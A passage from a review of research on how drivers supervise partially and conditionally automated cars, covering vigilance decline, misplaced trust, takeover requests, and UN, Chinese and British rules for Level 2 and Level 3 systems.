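Neither experiment can answer this question. The Tesla study compared automated with manual driving but reported no test of change over time. The 2018 simulator study tested change over time but had no manual drive for comparison.

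Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe a later study by Biondi and others, in which people drove four models of Level 2 car on real roads and responded to signals over eight successive periods. Their responses slowed more over time with the automation on than with it off. In the later simulator comparison by Greenlee and colleagues, people detected fewer hazards as time passed, with or without automation. But Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the road* that only those in the automated car became worse at distinguishing hazards from harmless vehicles.

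Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people spend an hour driving a simulator by hand and another hour only monitoring it. During monitoring, brain activity associated with fatigue was higher and people's eyes were closed for more of the time. Both signs of fatigue increased over the hour, whether people were driving or monitoring. The study did not measure whether they missed hazards.

Some evidence points the other way. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver's arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation*, tested 48 drivers in four Level 2 cars on interstates, recording heart activity, brain waves and reactions to signals. A 2021 analysis of on-road driving used several of the same measures and found very strong evidence that neither heart activity nor reactions differed between manual and partially automated driving. Its drivers were new to the technology, and people who have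 used it for months may behave differently. Alertness could also have fallen faster during automated driving without changing the average, if people began those drives slightly more alert.

The choice of test seems to matter too. According to McWilliams and Ward, responses to a single repeated signal tend to slow during automated driving, but responses in tasks with two different signals do not consistently slow. Researchers who asked people to look out for a particular billboard or for red cars found no significant decline. Having something to look for may keep people alert, which would hide the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

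People's reactions probably slow during a long supervised drive. It is much less certain how many real hazards they miss as a result, because the clearest evidence comes from a task with a hazard every mile.

Drivers may also still pay attention, but to the wrong things. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with the automation on, then gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards they passed. With the automation on, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them afterwards.

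### Trust in ordinary traffic

The drivers in the Dutch study by Stapel and colleagues had less opportunity to become inattentive, because their Toyota needed continual help with steering. If the driver stopped helping, the car began to swerve and eventually switched off its steering support. The researchers had planned to test what happened when people left as much of the steering to the car as they safely could, but the car's need for continual help made this impossible.

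During the hour-long route, an experimenter asked people every 40 seconds how much they trusted the situation and, if they were using the automation, how much they trusted it. Trust in the situation was 8 percentage points higher than trust in the automation. Stapel and colleagues think the difference reflects drivers' confidence in themselves. A driver who expects to catch the car's mistakes can feel safe without entirely trusting it.

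Trust in the automation averaged 65% and did not vary measurably with the driving conditions or with how often the driver and the car disagreed. But people said they were less comfortable using it in unstable traffic and on roundabouts than on monotonous or congested motorways. They also said they would watch the road about as much as when driving by hand, or slightly more. However, they were fairly willing to use the automation when tired (71% agreement on average) or bored (67%), which is when they would probably supervise it worst.

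The researchers also tested whether a car could tell from its driver's body that the driver felt at risk:

- Over whole stretches of road, body signals were only weakly related to the conditions, and sometimes in the opposite direction to the one expected.
- Averaged over many risky events, skin conductance gave the clearest response, but it stood out from normal driving in fewer than half the cases. Pupil size and heart rate increased only during hard braking or when the car steered to stop itself leaving the lane.
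- For individual events, a neural network could not pick out the risky ones from body signals at all.

A supervision system would need to recognise individual events, so these signals are not much use for it yet.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested a car that seemed to need almost no help. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a specially equipped Volvo XC90 as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car ahead swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, and the supervising driver had about three seconds before the Volvo reached the obstacle.

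In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The Volvo braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six people steered to avoid it, one of them before the car braked.

In the other two experiments, the Volvo did not brake, and 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

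| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Half-hour class with videos | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The manual said the driver had to supervise continuously, and the class explicitly covered objects the car could not detect.

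All five people in the 16-person group who crashed were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. One recalled being about to steer but expecting the car to avoid the bag. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. Across the two experiments, people who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

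Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. That is the most natural reading of the interviews, but it probably doesn't fully explain the crashes. Among the people who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. People also rated their trust afterwards, when "I trusted the car" was an obvious explanation for having done nothing.

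The 28% crash rate is not an estimate for real roads, because the obstacles were soft, two experimenters sat in the car, and some participants said a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous. No group drove by hand, so some of the participants who crashed might have hit the obstacle without automation too.

### Seeing a hazard and expecting the car to fail

A supervising driver has to judge both whether there is a hazard and whether the car will handle it. In simplified form:

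chance of a crash = chance that the obstacle is in the way × chance that the car fails to avoid it

Suppose a driver is certain that a stationary car is blocking her lane, but thinks the automation fails to stop for such a car only 1 time in 100. She will estimate a 1% chance of a crash. If the automation cannot detect stationary cars, the real chance is close to 100% unless she acts. Her estimate is then too low by a factor of about 100, even if she has perfect eyesight and is paying full attention.

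Her mistake may even come from reasonable learning. Under a simple statistical rule, the chance of failure after n successes and no failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). That is 10% after 8 successes and 1% after 98. The rule works if the next event resembles the earlier ones, but braking smoothly behind a moving car is weak evidence that the automation will stop for a rubbish bag. One driver who crashed told Victor and colleagues that the car had seemed trustworthy because it had kept braking for the car ahead.

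A driver who waits to see what the car will do also has less time to react. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. Three seconds before impact, the obstacle is 58 metres away, so the driver has about 1.8 seconds to react. If she waits until two seconds before impact, when the Volvo braked in the first experiment, she has only 0.8 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and press the pedal.

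In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes to distinguish seeing a hazard from acting on it. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town, twice manually and twice with a Level 2 system that let them take their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. In half of these events, the pedestrian or car then moved into the driver's path.

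People first looked at those hazards at about the same time in both modes, but acted later with the automation on. The times below are relative to the start of the hazard.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.6 s before | 0.4 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | At about the same moment | 0.7 s after |
| Car turning across | 1.6 s before | 0.6 s before |

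At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres during a one-second delay. When the pedestrian stopped at the kerb instead of crossing, people were also much less likely to react with the automation on. Under the researchers' model, a typical driver would react to a pedestrian coming from the right after dark 42% of the time when driving by hand and 5% of the time when supervising.

People may have waited until they were sure they needed to intervene, because Lee and colleagues had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible. Someone driving by hand can simply ease off the accelerator, but a supervising driver had to brake, steer or press a button, which switched the system off. Misplaced trust doesn't easily explain this delay, because Lee and colleagues had told everyone that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard.

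Ratings of clips don't capture most of what supervising an automated car for longer involves. Even the one-third of Xiang's viewers who foresaw an incident did not have to decide whether to take over from a car that usually manages without help.

### Fifty needless interventions for every two needed ones

A reluctance to step in also makes sense when trouble is rare. Suppose that a drive contains 1,000 moments at which the driver could intervene, and that the car needs help at only two of them. A driver who catches 90% of the moments when the car needs help and wrongly reacts to 5% of the others will make:

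- needed interventions: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- needless interventions: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

About 96% of this driver's interventions are needless, even though she is good at telling the two kinds of moment apart. She can reduce these by waiting for stronger signs of trouble, but then she will miss more real trouble. The table shows what happens if her sensitivity (d′) stays at 2.93 and only her threshold for acting changes.

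| Wrongly reacts to | Needless interventions | Catches | Best if a miss is this many times as costly as a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 90% | About 290 |
| 1% | 10 | 73% | About 40 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 44% | About 4 |

The last column shows why experience can be misleading. A serious crash is far more than four times as bad as an unnecessary tap on the brake, so the driver who makes 50 needless interventions may have the right threshold. But she experiences the unpleasantness of all 50, perhaps with an annoyed passenger beside her, while a driver who hardly ever reacts may go for months without any bad consequences. So the better the car gets, the more experience encourages drivers to react less. Needless hard braking can also cause a crash, so the best threshold is not simply the lowest one.

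In the follow-up with the Audis, people started to react less, and false alarms fell as the drive went on. The researchers think people may have been adjusting to the drop in dangerous cars, from 10% during practice to about 5% in the main drive. However, false alarms stayed level in the 2018 experiment and rose in the later comparison with manual driving, so a long drive doesn't always make people more reluctant to respond. Pressing a button is also easier than taking over a car.

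### Reminders, training and breaks

Reminders to watch the road change where people look. In the Volvo experiments, a message appeared if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time, or for most of a longer period. The median share of off-road glances lasting over two seconds fell from 11.3% without reminders to 7.0% with them. Nobody who received reminders in the 16-person group looked away for more than eight seconds. These people had also read more detailed instructions, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference.

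Reminders cannot warn a driver that the car is about to fail, and they can be irritating. In interviews with Tesla users for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said that when they forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or on a call, the car beeped and made them take over. Another sometimes switched Autopilot off by accident while trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel.

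Studies disagree on whether keeping hands on the wheel helps. In the Volvo experiments it did not reduce crashes: 30% of those reminded to hold the wheel hit the obstacle, against 23% of those who were not. But with 30 people in each group, the true effect could be a sizeable benefit or harm. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Hussain and others in which people reacted faster to unannounced failures when their hands were on the wheel. Holding the wheel should save time once a driver has decided to steer, but it doesn't help a driver who still expects the car to steer.

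The evidence on training is just as uncertain. The crash rate was 27% after the half-hour class and 31% after the two-page manual. Given the size of the groups, the class could have lowered the rate by as much as 30 percentage points or raised it by 20. The class did not prevent every crash, perhaps because half an hour of faultless driving influenced people more than a class they had taken up to two weeks earlier. Letting people experience a failure might work better, but in the 16-person group, five people still hit the rubbish bag even though the Volvo had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before.

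Spoken messages are more promising for hazards that someone else already knows about. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 39 people who steered a simulated car that controlled its own speed. Electronic signs over the road showed messages, one of which required the driver to take full control. When the car also read the messages aloud, people processed them better. Their brain activity and driving also suggested that they stayed more vigilant between messages, when they only had to watch for the car ahead braking. But this was Level 1 automation, so people had to steer and had more to do than a Level 2 driver.

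An occasional distraction might help drivers stay vigilant. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found that people's vigilance in a simulated partially automated car declined less when they took infrequent breaks to do something unrelated to driving. People who did an extra driving-related task did not benefit as much. A Level 2 driver cannot safely take such a break while the car is moving, because the car may need help during it, so a practical alternative is probably to stop for a rest or drive by hand for a while.

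Displays that show how certain the system is could address the driver's expectations more directly. In the earlier experiment with abstract bars, people who saw the system's uncertainty took control sooner. But such a display can only help if the system can detect its own uncertainty, and a car that has not detected a rubbish bag may still display complete certainty.

Victor and colleagues propose two solutions. Either the car must not depend on the driver to avoid a crash, or it must be unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the car is only assisting. The Toyota in the Dutch study comes close to the second, but Stapel and colleagues staged no failures, so it remains to be tested whether such drivers would also brake sooner for an obstacle the car had missed.

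## What the rules for Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

Some supervising drivers on the Volvo test track watched an obstacle approach and did nothing. UN Regulation 171, for Level 2, addresses this weakness by requiring the car to check that its driver is paying attention. UN Regulation 157, for Level 3, instead requires the car to drive well enough that nobody has to watch.

Both regulations set conditions for approving cars, while each country's traffic law determines what a driver may do behind the wheel. But the regulations assume that drivers will behave in certain ways, and experiments give some idea of whether they do.

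### The takeover request in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers within its lane and controls its speed without the driver's help. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a safe stop (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

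While the system is on, it must "manage all situations including failures". It can hand the driving back through a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request. The reason may be an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, or an unexpected one, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver is using one of the car's screens for something else, that content disappears as soon as the request starts.

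The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond. After that, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop. The car can begin the manoeuvre sooner if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Few people can buy a Level 3 car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which they work. The rules may also change, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a separate, general UN regulation on automated driving systems.

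### What the 0.4 seconds is for

Under Regulation 157, a car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver responds as follows:

1. The other vehicle moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which makes it a possible danger.
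2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver starts to brake.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when a vehicle doing 20 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap closes at 11.1 metres per second. It shrinks by 12.8 metres before the model driver starts to brake and by another 11.3 metres before the two speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of about 24 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is larger, a Level 3 car must avoid the collision too. If it is smaller, the model driver would crash, but the car must still avoid a collision if it safely can.

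The 0.4 seconds is therefore part of a standard for the car. It applies to an imaginary driver who is already driving and paying attention, and it starts only after the other vehicle has visibly moved. Xiang and colleagues used the same figure differently, stopping their clips 0.4 seconds before the incident, when there may have been nothing to see.

The figure also does not measure how quickly a passive viewer notices danger. Lee and colleagues found that, in a simulated town, people supervising a Level 2 car acted up to a second later than when they drove by hand. If the model driver reacted a second later, the gap needed in the example would grow from 24 to 35 metres.

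### Regulation 171 and the driver who must supervise

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed but leave the driver responsible. Its original text, in force since September 2024, classifies these systems as SAE Level 2.

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, all the time | The car |
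| What the car checks about the driver | Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both | Whether the driver is available to take over |
| What happens if the driver does not respond | Warnings, then a complete stop | A minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Who must make sure the car obeys traffic rules | The driver, although the car should aim to follow them in manoeuvres it starts itself | The car |

The regulation warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less carefully they will supervise it, and that they may even mistake it for full automation. It also acknowledges that driver monitoring relies on physical signs and cannot directly detect whether a driver is paying attention.

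All five people who crashed in Volvo's 16-person group were looking at the road for the last five seconds before the crash, so a camera that tracked their eyes would not have detected a problem. Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to provide educational material, but states that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will understand it. The results of Volvo's half-hour class suggest that drivers may fail to act even after a lesson.

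The regulation relies on the driver most heavily for compliance with traffic rules. When the driver starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, the system assists without ensuring that the manoeuvre is legal. Even for manoeuvres that the system starts, UNECE accepts that full compliance may be impossible because rules vary so much between countries. The driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

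Xiang's clips give some reason to worry about that assumption. Half of them showed bad lane changes or traffic violations, and the cars generally gave no warning. A driver supervising a car approved under Regulation 171 may have to catch the same kinds of mistake, although the systems in the clips were not necessarily approved under it.

Both UN regulations also define an imminent collision, as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. For a stationary obstacle, the distance at which this applies is speed² ÷ 10:

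| Speed | Distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 1.7 s |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 3.6 s |

A driver who waits for the same time to collision at every speed will therefore react too late on a fast road. Drivers could easily make this mistake, since the simulator participants who followed another car at a fixed headway rated the risk about the same at 50 and 150 km/h. But a stationary obstacle might worry people more than a moving car does.

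### China's standard and its draft traffic law

China published a mandatory safety standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems (a Level 4 car does not need a person to take over) but excludes automated parking. According to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), the standard replaces a recommended one from 2024.

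A Level 3 car will have to monitor whether its driver is able to take over. The system must also be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver, according to 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over"). Manufacturers will have to tell users what the system can and cannot do and when the user's role changes. They can do this on their websites and the car's display as well as in the manual.

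Monitoring whether a driver is able to take over is different from making them supervise. A Level 3 driver who is reading may still be able to resume driving in good time, but one who is asleep cannot. A camera can probably distinguish reading from sleeping, but it is much harder to detect whether a driver who has just looked up understands the traffic.

The standard is about the vehicle, while a draft Chinese traffic law deals with who is responsible when something goes wrong. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that Beijing seems inclined to make the carmaker liable for crashes and violations that happen while a Level 3 system is active. This fits the SAE definition of Level 3.

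It would also make the moment of handover very important. Suppose a car requests a takeover, the driver takes the wheel five seconds later, and the car crashes one second after that. The system is no longer active, but the driver has been in control for only a second and may not know what is around the car. A fair rule would have to consider what the driver could have noticed in that time.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

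Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The wording is similar to Regulation 157's, but the Act sets no reaction times for this standard.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (March 2026) describes six workshops on what people think "careful and competent" means. The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Opinions differed widely. One person thought half of British drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the top 5%. Most drivers believed most people on the road met the standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester believed this.

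The share of people who called the benchmark reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, once the organisers had explained that it was meant to be well above average driving. The benchmark's wording alone therefore does not convey how high the standard is.

When participants discussed scenarios in which something had gone wrong, they rarely accepted that the circumstances excused the driver, and usually said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. This was partly sensible, because the organisers had already told them that the standard was high. But hindsight bias may also have played a part, since they knew that an incident had happened. The UN's model driver, by contrast, can't avoid every collision. In the earlier example, it crashes if a slow vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead.

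Because of this difference, a Level 3 car could meet its legal standard in a real crash and still look incompetent to most people who hear about the crash.

The workshop report recommends using video of simulations or real trials to show the public what automated vehicles can do. Several participants wanted this, and some said that "seeing is believing". But when asked which single kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety figures, and only 8 chose evidence from difficult or rare situations, such as simulation results or video.

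Their caution seems wise. Video can show whether a car leaves room for a cyclist or slows before a blind bend, and participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour like this, but it cannot easily show how often the car fails. If 100 hours of randomly chosen footage contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100 hours (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A promotional film would be far shorter, and the company might have chosen the best clips.

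Viewers may also misjudge the footage. People who watched videos of New Zealand roads overlooked power poles and ditches, and people who rated crossings in Vancouver gave slightly worse scores to cars they believed were driving themselves. Video would be more useful if an independent body chose the clips, included some failures, and published the clips with the failure rate.

### Telling Level 3 drivers what their job is

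Explaining the driver's role is an obvious way to prevent misuse, and the new Chinese standard requires it. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, tested whether reminding drivers of that role made any difference. In a simulator study in the United States, 134 people watched an introductory video about the levels of automation and the Level 3 system they would use. The video ended with a reminder to keep paying attention to hazards and be ready to take over for half of them, and with possible benefits of more advanced automation for the rest, which the researchers expected to inflate people's opinion of the system.

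Everyone then had three drives of 7 to 10 minutes while doing arithmetic on a tablet. Each drive ended with a worrying event:

| Drive | Event | Did the driver have to take over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car changed lanes late and passed close to a slower vehicle | No |
| 2 | A bus hid a broken-down vehicle ahead | Yes |
| 3 | The car braked late for a slower vehicle | No |

One chime meant the system might not be able to handle the situation, and three meant the driver had to take over. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they watched the road or how well they took over. The share of time spent looking at the road fell by roughly a fifth from one drive to the next in both groups.

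Explanations may still be useful despite this result. Everyone had learned about the driver's duties earlier in the video, so the experiment tested only the effect of the ending. The researchers had also told everyone that their pay would depend on safety as well as arithmetic, which probably mattered more than a closing message.

The reminder also blurred the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3, because watching constantly for hazards is the driver's job at Level 2. If a driver has to keep watching a "Level 3" car for it to be safe, the car isn't doing the monitoring that Level 3 requires.

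On later drives, people took over with more time to spare and steered and braked less sharply. Souders and colleagues see this as evidence that hands-on practice helps. They may be right, but everyone did the drives in the same order and the events differed between drives, so some of the improvement could have come from easier events later on.

### Choosing when to switch the system on

Perceived risk still matters at Level 3, because the driver decides whether to use the system. Tomasevic, Young and colleagues (2022), in *A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation*, studied this choice with 40 people in a driving simulator in Australia. The participants drove twice manually and twice with the automation on. Each drive included a clear stretch of road and four more demanding situations, and the simulation paused in each one so that participants could answer questions.

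During manual drives, they rated how willing they were to switch the automation on, from 1 (very unwilling) to 4 (very willing).

| Situation | Average willingness to switch on |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 3.16 |
| Following another vehicle 1.5 seconds behind | 2.56 |
| Giving way at a junction | 2.35 |
| Rain and fog | 2.29 |
| Oncoming car signalling to overtake | 1.99 |

Demanding situations also made people more willing to take back control during automated drives, even though the researchers had told them that the system could handle every situation on the drive. Either people did not fully believe this, or they preferred to deal with difficult situations themselves.

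People felt less safe in all four demanding situations, but this does not fully explain their willingness to switch the system on. Rain and fog felt the least safe, about 40 points below the clear road on a 100-point scale, while people were least willing to use the system when the oncoming car signalled. Perhaps they doubted that a computer could tell what another driver was about to do.

Tomasevic and colleagues measured stated willingness, and people might choose differently in their own cars. Regulation 157 would also remove some of these choices, because it does not allow automated lane keeping on roads with oncoming traffic and no barrier. But if drivers do choose as they said they would, they will mostly use automation on clear, easy roads. That suits a Level 3 system, but Level 2 drivers would be using the system where supervising it is most boring.

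### Taking over, with or without a request

A takeover request means the driver must act, but it doesn't necessarily mean there is danger, since the car may only be approaching its exit. The driver has to look around and judge how risky the situation is, possibly after several minutes of doing something else.

In the experiment by Souders and colleagues, people who had to resume control did so about five seconds after the first alert, well within the 10 seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they were watching the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. A driver may therefore take the wheel in time but still have a poor idea of what is happening outside the car.

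Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed takeovers on Dutch roads with eight professional driving assessors who also train examiners. The assessors sat in the back of a car, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. A hidden driver imitated an automated lane-keeping system in traffic jams, and the researchers had told the assessors beforehand that the system was simulated. Over nearly ten hours in total, the assessors received 84 takeover requests and said what they were thinking.

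When a request to take over came, drivers checked their mirrors and looked for the cause. If they could not see one, some wondered what they had missed. Including the reason in the request, such as "motorway exit" or "obstacle ahead", could shorten this search.

The assessors also took over 43 times without a request, or about once every 14 minutes. They often did so because they thought the car was too slow or was leaving too large a gap and they did not want to hold up other drivers, rather than in response to danger. The person running the session sometimes let such gaps grow, so there might be fewer interventions with a real system.

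People in the American simulator also took over readily, doing so 321 times across the three drives. Even if all 134 of them took over when they had to, at least 187 takeovers happened in the 268 drives where the car could have managed alone. The warning chime and the promise of pay for safe driving probably encouraged this.

Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time. Whether doing so improves safety depends on whether the driver or the system has the better view of the situation. A driver who has been watching may spot a problem early, but one who looks up from a tablet and grabs the wheel may turn a manageable event into a dangerous one.

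The Dutch assessors had been watching almost continuously, although the researchers had told them they didn't need to. One put it down to professional habit, and another thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Having to think aloud must also have kept their attention on the road. An owner who is answering emails, as Level 3 is meant to allow, will seldom intervene unprompted, because drivers perceive no risk from a danger they haven't seen.
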